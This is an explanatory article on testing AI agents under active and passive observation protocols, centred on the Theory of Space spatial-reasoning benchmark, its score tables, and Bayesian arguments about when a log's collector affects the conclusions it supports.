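# Active and passive observation protocols for testing AI agents: separating how an agent explores from what it concludes

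## Why test exploring and concluding separately?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly takes an action and observes the result. When it can see its environment only piece by piece, it can reach the same wrong answer by gathering the wrong evidence or by misreading good evidence. Evaluators run active and passive observation protocols side by side to find out which happened. In an active protocol, the model under test chooses its actions, receives the resulting observations and decides when to stop. In a passive protocol, it chooses no actions and reasons over observations that something else collected.

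Suppose an agent explores a flat with three rooms, and an evaluator then asks it where the lamp is. The agent answers that the lamp is by the window in the bedroom, but it is in the study. The agent may have guessed without ever opening the study door, or it may have seen the lamp there and then lost track of which room the lamp was in. Both cases are scored as one wrong answer, but they need different fixes. An agent that skipped the study needs to search more thoroughly, while more searching does little for an agent that had already seen the lamp but got its location wrong.

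### Partial observability, history and belief

The agent's situation is called partial observability, which means that the agent senses only a small part of the environment's state at a time. A card game with face-down cards is partially observable, whereas chess is fully observable because both players see the whole board.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard AI treatment of partial observability, opens with a robot lost in an office building. The robot moves from one hallway intersection to the next, but sometimes it overshoots or mistakes a corridor for a corner. After some wandering, it may be nearly sure that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance of the fifth. No single observation can tell it which floor it is on, so it has to remember what it did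 and what it saw.

An action is anything the agent does, such as stepping forward or turning round, and an observation is what it gets back. The history is the whole sequence of actions and observations. The belief is what the agent takes to be true, or likely, about the environment, including the parts it cannot currently see. Kaelbling and colleagues define a belief as a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in. They point out that a properly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the current state, so an agent that has one no longer needs to keep the history.

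In their smallest example, four squares lie in a row, and the third from the west is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look identical. A move goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that runs into a wall stays put. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be on any of the three blank squares. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 10%, 45% and 45%. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and they become 10%, 16% and 74%. The fourth square is now the most likely because a robot on the second square would very probably have stepped onto the goal, whereas a robot already against the east wall would very probably have stayed there. An agent that ignored these two observations would have exactly the same history but a much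 worse belief about where it was.

In light notation, call the hidden state *S* and the history up to step *t* *h*ₜ. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, a benchmark of simulated rooms that uses both protocols, write the agent's aim as

*B*ₜ(*S*) ≈ P(*S* | *h*ₜ)

The left-hand side is the belief the agent holds, and the right-hand side is the probability of each possible state given the history, which is what the evidence supports. If the agent concludes badly, *B*ₜ differs from P(*S* | *h*ₜ). When it explores badly, *B*ₜ may match P(*S* | *h*ₜ) perfectly and still be of little use, because the history leaves most possibilities open. For example, an agent that never opened the study door would be unsure where the lamp is even if it reasoned flawlessly.

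### Two roles and two protocols

Kaelbling and colleagues split their agent into a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator computes the new belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation. The policy uses the new belief to pick the next action. Evaluators of language models separate two similar roles. The explorer is whatever chooses the observations, and the reasoner is whatever draws conclusions from them.

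In the 1998 design, an engineer could remove one component and test it alone. Nobody can do that with a language model, because one network does both jobs, and the belief that will answer the question about the lamp also steers the next step. An evaluator can instead use a passive protocol, which replaces the explorer from outside. Something other than the model explores and produces an observation log, the recorded sequence of actions and observations, and the model reads the log and answers. Often a scripted explorer does this, a fixed program that explores by rule and so produces the same kind of log for every model. In the active protocol, according to the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of Theory of Space, the model also has to decide where to move, which way to look, and when it has gathered enough.

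Adding a passive test can distinguish models that score the same on the active one. Suppose model A gets the lamp into view in 60% of flats and correctly reports its place in 80% of the flats where it saw it. Model B sees the lamp in 80% of flats and reports its place correctly in 60% of those. Ignoring lucky guesses, both score 48% on the active protocol, and repeating that test would not distinguish them. If both models are then given logs from a scripted explorer that always finds the lamp, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. The active-passive gap, which is the passive score minus the active one, is 32 points for A and 12 for B. In the active test, A lost most of its points by failing to get the lamp into view, while B lost most of its points by misreporting the place of a lamp it had seen.

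The word "passive" has no settled meaning in the literature, so results tables are easy to misread. In the experiments with *EviSeek* (2026), a system for gathering information in simulated scenes, the "Passive" condition gives the model only the question and a single image of the scene, with no history, which leaves it short of evidence. A passive model that instead reads a thorough log may have more evidence than it would have collected for itself. The first kind of passive score can therefore be lower than an active score, and the second higher.

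### What older benchmarks measure

Zhang and colleagues sort earlier benchmarks into two groups, those in which evaluators give the model its observations and those in which the agent has to complete a task.

Tests with fixed observations first used short texts describing where things are, then single images, and later sets of views and video. VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Thinking in Space*, is typical of the later tests. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors, such as how many cabinets a room has, how far the keyboard is from the television, and in what order certain objects appear. Someone had already filmed each room, so the model never chooses a view. When the benchmark came out, people averaged 79% and the best model was 33 points behind. Models have since come close to people on tests with fixed inputs. Rasheed, Kurpath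 and colleagues (2026) report in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0 against 95.8 for humans on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, and 89.6 against 94.1 on reasoning in three dimensions and across several views.

Those scores measure how well a model uses evidence it has been given. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking in Space*, object that such tests can't show whether a model failed because it missed the evidence or because it misused it, and that a success shows little about whether the model could have found the evidence itself. The first half of that objection seems too strong. If somebody has checked that the video contains the answer, a wrong answer must come from how the model handled the video, and researchers can then look for the specific cause. Yang and colleagues examined 163 wrong answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the best model on VSI-Bench,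 and traced about 71% to faulty spatial reasoning rather than to other causes such as unrecognised objects or misunderstood language. The second half of the objection holds, because a test with fixed observations can be a good test of reasoning but doesn't measure exploration.

Tests of task completion have the opposite problem. The agent acts, and the evaluator checks whether it completed the task. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), for example, has 1,128 tasks in four environments, from household chores down to basic navigation and object handling. The main measure for these tests is the success rate. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists two refinements. Goal-condition success gives partial credit, so an agent that cleaned the mug but never put it in the coffee maker gets half. Success weighted by path length lowers the score for a roundabout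 route.

Neither refinement separates exploring from concluding. An agent may take a long route because it searches haphazardly, or because it found the sink early and then forgot where it was. A bare success rate is even less informative. GPT-6 Astra completes 78% of the robotic navigation episodes that Rasheed and colleagues ran, using its own camera view and no map. That figure alone does not show whether, in the remaining 22%, it failed to look in the right direction or misjudged what it saw.

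A success rate can hide the stage at which an agent fails. In *EmbodiedLab*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simulated laboratory where an agent controls a robot arm to find something out, such as the concentration of an acid. They note that most manipulation benchmarks name the desired end state in the instruction, which leaves the agent nothing to find out. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the 35 tasks. Gao and colleagues also checked every run against a series of milestones, including the point at which the instrument readings were sufficient for an answer. Among the strongest agents, between 49% and 56% of failed runs failed after that point. Some of these runs ended in a number outside the tolerance and others in an unfinished experiment, so they were not all errors of reasoning. Still, in about half the failures the agent already had enough readings,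 which the success rate alone does not show.

A model's scores from the two families can also diverge. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) grades agents both on finishing tasks and on answering questions about the trajectories. The small model GPT-5.4-Nano finished only 20% of its tasks but answered 54% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 finished 83% and answered 74% correctly. With only the question scores, an evaluator would think the two models much closer at finishing tasks than they are.

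### An early benchmark with both modes

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) already combines a recorded mode and an exploring mode in one benchmark. It contains 1,636 questions that people wrote about more than 180 real homes and offices, such as where the paper bag is or whether another cookie jar would fit on the shelf. In the recorded mode, the model answers from the history of a tour. For 557 of the questions, all set in scanned homes that a simulator can reproduce, there is also an exploring mode, in which the agent starts where the recorded tour began and has to gather its own observations. Annotators had checked the questions against the recorded tour, so each question is known to be answerable.

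The best model at the time was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could take images as input. In the scanned homes it scored 46.6 with the recorded tour and 41.8 in exploring mode. It is tempting to read this as an early active-passive gap, but there are two things wrong with that reading. The standard error on each score is about three points, so a difference of 4.8 could easily be noise. (For a version of GPT-4 that worked from text descriptions of the objects in the scene, the two scores were 34.0 and 34.4, and GPT-4 with no view of the home at all got 35.5.)

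The other, more basic problem is that GPT-4V did not choose where to go. Majumdar and colleagues used frontier exploration, a routine that heads for the boundary between seen and unseen space regardless of the question. The recorded tours of the same homes also came from a hand-written rule, meant to imitate how a person looks around. Both scores therefore come from the same model reasoning over logs from two different scripts, so both tests are passive in the sense used here. Majumdar and colleagues attributed part of the drop to the logs, because exhaustive exploration produces longer histories with much that is irrelevant to the question. They presented the routine as the simplest possible baseline and left better exploration to others.

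Once the model does its own exploring, evaluators can use the comparison to infer whether its failures come from exploration or reasoning. If a model does well when it reads a good log but badly when it has to explore for itself, it can evidently draw the right conclusions from good evidence, so its exploration is the likely problem. If it does badly even with the good log, the problem is at least partly its reasoning. The lamp example gave a clear result because its numbers were invented for that purpose. With real models, the inference holds only under certain conditions, which an evaluator has to check before attributing a failure to exploration.

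## How does the Theory of Space benchmark run both protocols, and what did it find?

In Theory of Space, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the model itself explores in one condition and a script explores in the other. In OpenEQA, a hand-written rule chose the route in both modes. The name "Theory of Space" is modelled on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. In this benchmark, the model has to work out the layout of some rooms.

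### The rooms, the actions and the questions

A program generates each scene. The standard version has three connected rooms, each a six-by-six grid containing four household objects. Every object occupies one square and, in the underlying map, faces north, south, east or west. The model starts at a random position. It receives the number of rooms and the names of all 12 objects, but not their locations, so it can always detect when its search is incomplete.

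The model has four actions besides stopping. Goto moves it to an object it can see, and Rotate turns it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Observe returns whatever lies within a 90-degree field of view. Query gives the exact coordinates of a visible object, but counts twice as much as Observe toward the effort of exploring. The models hardly ever used Query, so Zhang and colleagues measured that effort in steps, with a limit of 20.

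Each layout exists in two versions. In the text world, an observation is a short description such as "chair is front-left and near", with five possible directions and six bands of distance. "Near" means up to two squares away, and "mid" means more than two and up to four. In the image world, the model gets a 384-by-384-pixel picture from a 3D simulator. It also gets two reference pictures, one to calibrate distances and angles and one that shows the front of each object. Both versions use the same rooms, so a model that does well in text and badly in images presumably has trouble with visual perception.

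To explore, the model only has to choose which picture to look at next and when to stop. It doesn't have to steer or avoid collisions. According to the dataset's documentation, Zhang and colleagues rendered the pictures in advance, in four directions from the starting point and from the position of each object and door. With 12 objects and two doorways, that makes about 60 views per scene.

The model explores before it sees any questions. They could be about any part of the layout, so it has to learn all of it, unlike the agent in the lamp example, which had only one thing to find. Zhang and colleagues asked three questions of each of nine types in each of 100 scenes, for a total of 2,700 questions per setting.

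Five of the nine kinds test what they call route knowledge, meaning knowledge of space as somebody walking through it would have it:

- give the direction and distance from one object to another
- say where an object would appear to somebody standing at another object and facing the same way as it does (perspective taking)
- predict what a given series of moves would bring into view
- name the object at which one must be standing to have a given view (perspective decision)
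- work out which moves lead to a given view

The other four test survey knowledge, the kind a map holds. In one, the model has to give coordinates for all the objects. In another, mental rotation, it has to list the order in which objects would pass in front of it if it turned a full circle and could see through walls. In the remaining two, it has to predict the view from a given position and find the position from a given view.

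None of the questions is multiple choice, so guessing earns little. Some give partial credit, such as half a point for a correct direction with the wrong distance.

### The two scripts

The passive condition uses the same nine kinds of question. Zhang and colleagues wrote two scripts for it, SCOUT for the image world and STRATEGIST for the text world.

SCOUT is the simpler one. It looks in all four directions from the starting point. When it has found a doorway, it enters the next room, looks in all four directions again, and carries on in a fixed order until it has observed every room. It never asks itself what it still doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues consider this enough for the image world because a picture contains fairly precise cues about distance. They report that SCOUT reaches its target coverage in about nine steps. (Four looks in each of three rooms would make 12, and they don't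 explain the difference.)

In the text world, one look from one place often isn't enough to locate an object. Suppose the description puts a lamp at "front-left" and "mid". Three grid squares fit that description: one to the left and two ahead, two to the left and two ahead, or two to the left and three ahead. The agent can't work out which is correct by reasoning alone, but it can with a second look from the right place. Suppose there is a chair three squares straight ahead of the start. From the chair, facing left, the lamp would be "front-left, near" if it were on the first square, "front-left, mid" on the second and "front, near" on the third.

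STRATEGIST looks for views of this kind. It begins with a full turn, as SCOUT does, and then keeps a list, for every object in the room, of the squares where that object could still be. After each observation it strikes out the squares that no longer fit, including those ruled out indirectly by what it has learned about other objects. Then it repeats a short routine:

1. It picks the object with the most squares left on its list.
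2. It moves to the viewpoint that would narrow that list the most.
3. It works out in which direction the most relations between that object and the others remain unsettled, and looks that way first.

When every object in the room is down to one square, STRATEGIST moves on to the next room.

The text and image worlds use different explorers. In the text world, STRATEGIST continues until the positions are certain, while in the image world, SCOUT makes one sweep per room and stops. The 18-point gap in text and the 11-point gap in images are each measured against a different explorer, so the smaller gap in images doesn't show that models explore better when they can see.

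### The scores

Zhang and colleagues tested six models. Three were proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL and InternVL-3.5, have downloadable weights. InternVL accepts at most ten images, so they tested it only in the text world. The table gives average scores in per cent for three-room scenes. The last two columns give the active-passive gap in points and the number of steps in the model's own exploration.

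| World | Model | Passive | Active | Gap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 11.1 | 17.2 |
| Images | Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 57.3 | 3.2 | 13.6 |
| Images | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1 | 29.6 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| Images | Qwen3-VL | 24.9 | 21.3 | 3.6 | 16.3 |
| Images | GLM-4.6V | 16.7 | 14.4 | 2.3 | 15.0 |
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 18.4 | 11.4 |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
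| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 7.7 | 18.7 |
| Text | Qwen3-VL | 45.6 | 36.8 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| Text | InternVL-3.5 | 37.4 | 30.6 | 6.8 | 15.0 |
| Text | GLM-4.6V | 23.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 14.5 |

All 11 gaps are positive, but the averages come without margins of error. If the 2,700 answers were independent and each scored as right or wrong, an average near 50% would have a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. GPT-5.2's gap in images would then be about eight standard errors, and Gemini's a little over two. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because 27 questions share each scene and, in the active condition, each exploration. Gemini's gap in images could therefore be very small.

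The most useful result for diagnosis is that the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the text world depends on who explores. GPT-5.2 scores about four points higher when both models work from STRATEGIST's logs, but Gemini scores more than nine points higher when each model explores for itself. With only the passive test, a reader would pick GPT-5.2 for an unfamiliar building. The active test alone wouldn't reveal that GPT-5.2 draws better conclusions from a thorough log.

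Small gaps are harder to interpret. GLM-4.6V scores only 16.7 in the image world even with a log that a script collected for it, so bad exploration can't lower its score much. Its gap there is the smallest, but this is little evidence that it explores well. The ranking also changes when the gap is measured as a share of the passive score. In the text world, GPT-5.2's gap in points is almost three times as large as GLM-4.6V's, but GPT-5.2 loses 20% of its score when it has to explore, while GLM-4.6V loses 28%.

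### Is exploration the bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues sum up the comparison on their project page as "Active exploration is the bottleneck", though the paper in places uses the more cautious phrase "a primary bottleneck". The table supports the claim that models lose points by exploring for themselves, but not that they lose most of their points this way.

Zhang and colleagues' most frequent example is GPT-5.2 in the image world. It scores 43 points short of full marks when given SCOUT's log, and another 11 points lower when it has to explore. For Gemini, the figures are 40 and 3. GPT-5.2 in the text world is the only one of the 11 pairings of model and world in which exploring accounts for more lost points than everything else. It scores 10 points short of full marks with the log, and another 18 points lower when it explores.

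Switching from text to images also lowers scores more than having to explore does. When given a log to read, GPT-5.2 scores 33 points lower with images than with text, Claude 31 points lower and Gemini 26. Part of that gap may come from the scripts, since SCOUT's logs are less thorough than STRATEGIST's. Still, in the image world, improving how these models interpret what they see would probably help more than improving how they explore.

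The results by question type show the same pattern. With images, GPT-5.2's losses from exploring for itself vary widely. Its score drops by 24 points on mental rotation and by 21 on giving all the objects' coordinates, and both tasks become harder as soon as a few objects are missing from the model's map. Its score on perspective taking doesn't drop (35.0 with the log and 36.7 after its own exploration). Those questions require knowing which way an object is facing, and Zhang and colleagues found that models are very bad at reading this from a picture. If a model can't answer a question even with a good log, we can learn almost nothing about how it explores from its score on that question. In text, where descriptions state an object's facing whenever it can be determined, GPT-5.2 loses 18 points on perspective taking.

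### How the models explored

Zhang and colleagues also read the exploration histories. GPT-5.2 tends to head for a new door as soon as it notices one, often before it has finished looking around the room, so it never sees some objects. It also retraces its steps. Gemini usually turns and scans before it moves on, much as SCOUT does. In the text world, it also tends to circle one object, pick a door it has seen, jump to a new object and circle that. They found no clear pattern in Claude's routes. These impressions are supported by a few example routes and no counts, but they fit the scores, since Gemini explores most like SCOUT and has the smallest gap of the three models.

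The paper's main explanation for GPT-5.2's gap is that the model stops exploring too soon, which is convincing for the text world. Zhang and colleagues tracked how much of the initial uncertainty about the objects' positions each model had removed after every step. GPT-5.2 removed a lot in its first few steps, then slowed down, and removed less overall than either Gemini or Claude. It stopped after 11.4 steps on average, with more than eight still available.

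Too few views is a less convincing explanation for images, where GPT-5.2 took 17.2 steps, nearly twice as many as SCOUT, and still scored 11 points lower than when it was given SCOUT's log. The problem looks more like badly chosen views, although a longer and messier history may also be harder to reason over.

Claude's results in the text world show why it helps to have both protocols. Claude gathered more information than GPT-5.2 but scored six points lower in the active test. The passive scores explain why. Given a log that determines every object's position, Claude scored only 73.6, compared with 90.4 for GPT-5.2, so it was worse at drawing conclusions from the evidence.

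Zhang and colleagues say that models need at least 14 steps, compared with nine for the script, and gain nothing from the extra steps. The 14-step minimum is roughly right for images, where the averages range from 13.6 to 19.6, but in text GPT-5.2 and Gemini both take fewer than 14. The nine-step figure is also for SCOUT, while the passive scores in the text world come from STRATEGIST, which aims for certainty rather than a short route. However, GPT-5.2 and Gemini also beat their own active scores in the text world when they read SCOUT's logs, so the shorter route was good enough to help them.

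### More rooms

If bad exploration causes the gap, a larger flat should make it worse, since there are more places to miss. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Gemini by adding scenes with two rooms and with four. In the four-room scenes, one main room connects to the other three, so an explorer has to keep coming back to it. They conclude that the gap widens with the number of rooms for both models, and the Stanford AI Lab repeats this in its plain-language account. These are the gaps in points, worked out from their tables:

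| World | Model | Two rooms | Three rooms | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 20.5 |
| Text | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Images | GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
| Images | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The claim holds in three of the four rows. The exception is Gemini in text, where the gap shrinks with every room added. The total change is only 2.6 points, which could be noise and is too small to conclude that Gemini explores larger flats better, but there is no sign of a widening gap either. The gap widens most clearly for GPT-5.2 in text, which is also the case with the best independent evidence of careless exploration.

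Gemini's scores don't always fall as rooms are added. Its active score in text rises from 80.6 with two rooms to 81.5 with three, then falls to 77.7 with four. Its passive score in images also rises before it falls.

GPT-5.2 averages 23.2 steps in the image version of the four-room scenes, which is impossible under a limit of 20. Either Zhang and colleagues raised the limit for the larger scenes without saying so, or the number counts something other than steps. Their appendix labels the same column "cost", and a Query counts as two. The limit affects how to interpret Gemini's average of 19.7 in both worlds. If it was 20, most of Gemini's runs must have ended at or near it, and the limit would explain some of Gemini's gap in four rooms. If it was higher, Gemini ended its runs without being cut off.

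### Where a model's own exploration did better

In some cases the gap is reversed, which the averages don't show. The clearest is perspective decision in the image world, where the model sees a view and has to name the object whose position it was taken from. Gemini scores higher on these questions in all three layouts when it has explored for itself: 63.0 against 53.8 with two rooms, 68.2 against 57.5 with three, and 60.3 against 58.7 with four. Each score is based on 300 questions, so the four-room difference could easily be chance, but the other two are more than twice their standard error.

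Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this result. One possible reason is that SCOUT sweeps each room from a single place, whereas a model that uses Goto stands at one object after another. If Gemini has stood at the lamp and faced the right way, it only has to recognise a picture it has already seen. GPT-5.2, by contrast, scores between 8 and 15 points lower on the same questions after its own exploration than after SCOUT's, in all three layouts. Gemini also does slightly better at mental rotation in text after its own exploration, but only by two or three points each time, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

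These reversals show that a passive score is not an upper limit on what a model can score when it explores for itself. A script's log is one particular set of views, more useful for some questions than for others, and a model can collect views that suit some questions better than the script's do.

### The human scores

Three people also explored the scenes. In images they averaged 96.4% in 9.8 steps, scoring far above every model and taking about as many steps as SCOUT. In text they averaged 86.7% in 10.8 steps. With instruments such as a protractor and compass to work out positions, they reached 99.0% in both worlds.

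People did better with pictures than with text descriptions, while the models did much worse with pictures. That contrast is large enough to hold up despite the small human sample, but the sample can't support finer comparisons, because the three people covered only five scenes in each world, compared with 100 for the models. In text, Gemini's score of 81.5 is only five points below the unaided human average, and Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude all beat the unaided humans at giving coordinates for all the objects.

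People didn't get SCOUT's or STRATEGIST's logs to read, so there is no human gap between active and passive scores to compare with the models'. GPT-5.2 scored 90.4 with STRATEGIST's logs, higher than the 86.7 that people scored without instruments, but those people had to find their own evidence. The human scores do show that about ten steps are enough to find the evidence needed to answer nearly every question, at least for someone who can interpret the pictures.

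### Newer models

The published Theory of Space scores stop at models from late 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. Scores on other benchmarks suggest that the best of these are much better at acting in order to see. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles that a model solves by acting and observing the result, Claude Opus 5.5 solves 93% of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%, while the other seven models tested average 26%. We can't safely assume that GPT-5.2's successors rush through doors as it did.

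The gap hasn't gone away. Liu and colleagues compared models that explored for themselves with the same models on a reference route. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 when exploring for itself and 85.6 on the reference route, a difference of 11.6 points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.7 and 89.7, a difference of 21 points. As with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in text, the ranking depends on the protocol, with GPT-6.1 Sol ahead on the reference route and Claude Opus 5.5 ahead when each model has to find its own evidence.

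## In theory, should it matter who chose the observations?

A passive protocol is a fair substitute for free exploration only if a reader should draw the same conclusions from a log regardless of who collected it. A perfect reasoner would do so, as long as the explorer knew nothing about the environment beyond what the log records. The proof takes a few lines of probability theory and also shows how the substitution can fail.

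### Why the explorer drops out

As before, *S* is the hidden state and *h*ₜ the history, with actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ and observations *o*₁ to *o*ₜ. Before reading the history, a reasoner gives each possible state a prior probability, P(*S*). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state after reading it (the posterior) is proportional to the prior times the chance that this history would have come about if *S* were the true state. That chance builds up step by step, as the explorer picks an action and the environment returns an observation:

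P(*S* | *h*ₜ) ∝ P(*S*) × ∏ P(*o*ᵢ | *S*, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ) × ∏ P(*a*ᵢ | *S*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ means the product of the terms for all the steps. The observation terms measure how well the state fits what the explorer saw. The action terms measure how likely the explorer was to act as it did.

Suppose the explorer has only its own history to go on. Whether it chooses carefully, carelessly or by tossing coins, given that history it is just as likely to open the study door when the lamp is inside as when it isn't. Each action term is then the same for every state, so it cancels when the reasoner divides by the total over all states to make the probabilities add up to one.

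For example, suppose the lamp is equally likely to be in the bedroom, the study or the kitchen, and an explorer looks in the bedroom and doesn't find it. If the explorer always starts with the bedroom, the action term is 1 for all three possibilities. If it picks a room at random, the term is 1/3 for all three. Either way, the lamp is now equally likely to be in the study or the kitchen, at 50% each.

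The probability of choosing an action cancels, but the action itself still matters because it appears in the observation terms. For example, "lamp, front-left, near" locates the lamp only if the reader knows where the observer was standing, so a usable log has to include the observer's moves.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that, for a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, the posterior given a history is the same whichever algorithm produced it. The order of the rounds therefore doesn't matter either. Likewise, in a flat where nothing moves, a perfect reasoner would reach the same conclusions from the same views in any order, if it knew where the explorer took each one.

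According to *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013), the result also holds where actions change the state of the environment, provided the prior does not depend on the explorer. An evaluator could break that condition by accident, for example by using a thorough script only in cluttered flats and a quick one in the rest. A reader who knew which script ran would then know whether the flat was cluttered before seeing any observations.

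The reader also needs the whole history. The bandit textbook gives a counterexample with two machines, A and B, and two rounds, in which the reader sees only the second round. Suppose the algorithm plays A in the second round only if its first pull paid out. A reader who knows this rule and sees A played can infer that the first pull paid out. That is evidence that A pays out if the algorithm started on A, or that B does if it started on B, so the posterior depends on the algorithm. An evaluator who keeps only the last ten steps of a long log creates the same problem, because the explorer chose those steps based on earlier ones that the reader can't see.

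### Deciding when to stop

The decision to stop exploring cancels in the same way. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) uses *c* for the probability of continuing after a given set of data. The probability of a log of *N* observations then includes a factor of *c* for each time the explorer continued and a factor of 1 − *c* for the time it stopped. If those factors depend only on the data so far, they are the same for every state.

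Gandenberger illustrates this with two scientists who test the same drug. One owns company stock and keeps treating patients until the results favour the drug to a set degree or the money runs out. The other fixes the number of patients in advance. If they happen to treat the same patients with the same outcomes, their data support the drug equally well. Many people find this hard to accept because the stockholder's procedure is indeed more likely to make a useless drug look good, but that likelihood describes the procedure before it has produced any data. *The likelihood principle and the reliability of experiments* (1999) calls this quality "reliability", meaning how well a planned experiment can be expected to distinguish between the hypotheses.

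The same distinction applies to exploring a flat. In the text version of Theory of Space, GPT-5.2 often stops early, which is a bad policy because it tends to leave objects unlocated. But once GPT-5.2 has stopped, its observations support the same conclusions whether it chose to stop or reached a step limit.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give an even shorter argument for rules that fix exactly when to stop. Anyone who knows the rule can see from the data that the explorer would stop there, so learning that it did stop adds no information. They trace the principle to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. They also point out that the prior must not depend on the stopping rule, and that some common priors do.

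Gandenberger adds an exception. Suppose a regulator suspects that the stockholder ran an undisclosed earlier trial and would have chosen such a risky stopping rule only if that trial had gone badly. The choice of rule is then evidence about the drug, because it may reflect data the regulator never saw.

### An explorer that knows more than the log

A prize is equally likely to be in any of four closed boxes, numbered 1 to 4. Everyone knows that the lid of box 3 is stuck, so an explorer can open only boxes 1, 2 and 4. It opens boxes 1 and 2 and finds both empty. Where is the prize?

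If the explorer was ignorant and picked two of the three boxes at random, boxes 3 and 4 are equally likely. Suppose instead that the explorer knew where the prize was and had instructions to open two empty boxes, choosing at random if it had a choice. If the prize is in box 3, all three of the other boxes are empty, and the explorer opens 1 and 2 one time in three. If the prize is in box 4, it has to open 1 and 2. The observations are the same as before, but the action terms now differ between the states:

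| Prize in | Chance that boxes 1 and 2 are empty | Chance that an ignorant explorer opens 1 and 2 | Posterior | Chance that an informed explorer opens 1 and 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Box 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Box 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 1/3 | 25% |
| Box 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 1 | 75% |

This is the Monty Hall problem with an extra box. The informed explorer avoided box 3 because of the lid, so that choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. It may have avoided box 4 because the prize was inside, which makes box 4 three times as likely as box 3 to hold the prize.

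A reader who doesn't know which kind of explorer produced the log has to weigh both possibilities. If the two seem equally likely, the reader should give box 4 a probability of 67%. So when the explorer may have had inside knowledge, even a perfect reasoner's answer depends on what the evaluator has said about where the log came from.

Psychologists have studied the case in which the informed explorer is trying to help. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, distinguish three ways of choosing examples. In weak sampling, the choice has nothing to do with the right answer, as with the ignorant explorer. In strong sampling, somebody picks at random among things that fit the answer, such as photographs of cats for the word "cat". In pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the answer picks the examples that will help a learner find it. With *d*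 for the examples and *H* for the answer, they write

P_teacher(*d* | *H*) ∝ P_learner(*H* | *d*)^α

The more a set of examples would raise the learner's belief in the right answer, the more likely the teacher is to choose it. The number α controls the strength of this preference. At zero, the teacher picks at random among examples consistent with the answer. A learner who knows that the teacher works this way uses P_teacher as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Since each side's choice then depends on the other's, Shafto and colleagues start from random examples and repeat the calculation until the results stop changing.

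They tested the model on 73 undergraduates with a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Students who played the teacher chose points, and a computer marked each one as inside or outside. When they chose points inside, they strongly preferred the corners, which received 87% of these points per unit of area, compared with 13% for the rest of the rectangle. Other students had to draw the rectangle from two marked points. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen the points, which a program had actually generated, drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Students who picked their own points showed no such tendency, though this comparison is imperfect because they also saw different points. Still, good reasoning should produce this difference, because two points at opposite corners identify a rectangle if a helpful teacher chose them but are compatible with many larger rectangles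 if somebody picked them blindly.

A log made by someone who knows the answer can therefore reveal it. For example, a person who films a flat for a question about the lamp will probably point the camera at the lamp. A model could then answer correctly by noticing what was filmed longest, and its passive score would partly measure how well it guesses that person's intentions.

### SCOUT and STRATEGIST

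Neither of the two Theory of Space scripts appears to have inside knowledge of this kind. Zhang and colleagues describe SCOUT as sweeping each room in a fixed order, and STRATEGIST as choosing its moves from lists of possible positions that it works out from its past observations. If the programs match those descriptions, the action terms cancel, and the routes give no hints about objects beyond what the logs show.

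The STRATEGIST script leaves a room only when each object in it has one possible square left, so a reader who has been told this rule can infer that the log contains enough to locate every object. A perfect reasoner gains nothing from the rule, because it could work out each object's square from the log anyway, but a fallible model might gain a good deal. Suppose one description of a lamp fits three squares. A model that has been told the rule can infer that something else in the log rules out two of them, and can reread the log to find it. A model that explored for itself can't infer this, because its observations may not settle where the lamp is. Telling models how the script works could therefore raise passive scores without improving their spatial reasoning.

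SCOUT's rule helps much less. It guarantees that the script has observed every room at least once, which a model could mostly work out from the log and the number of rooms.

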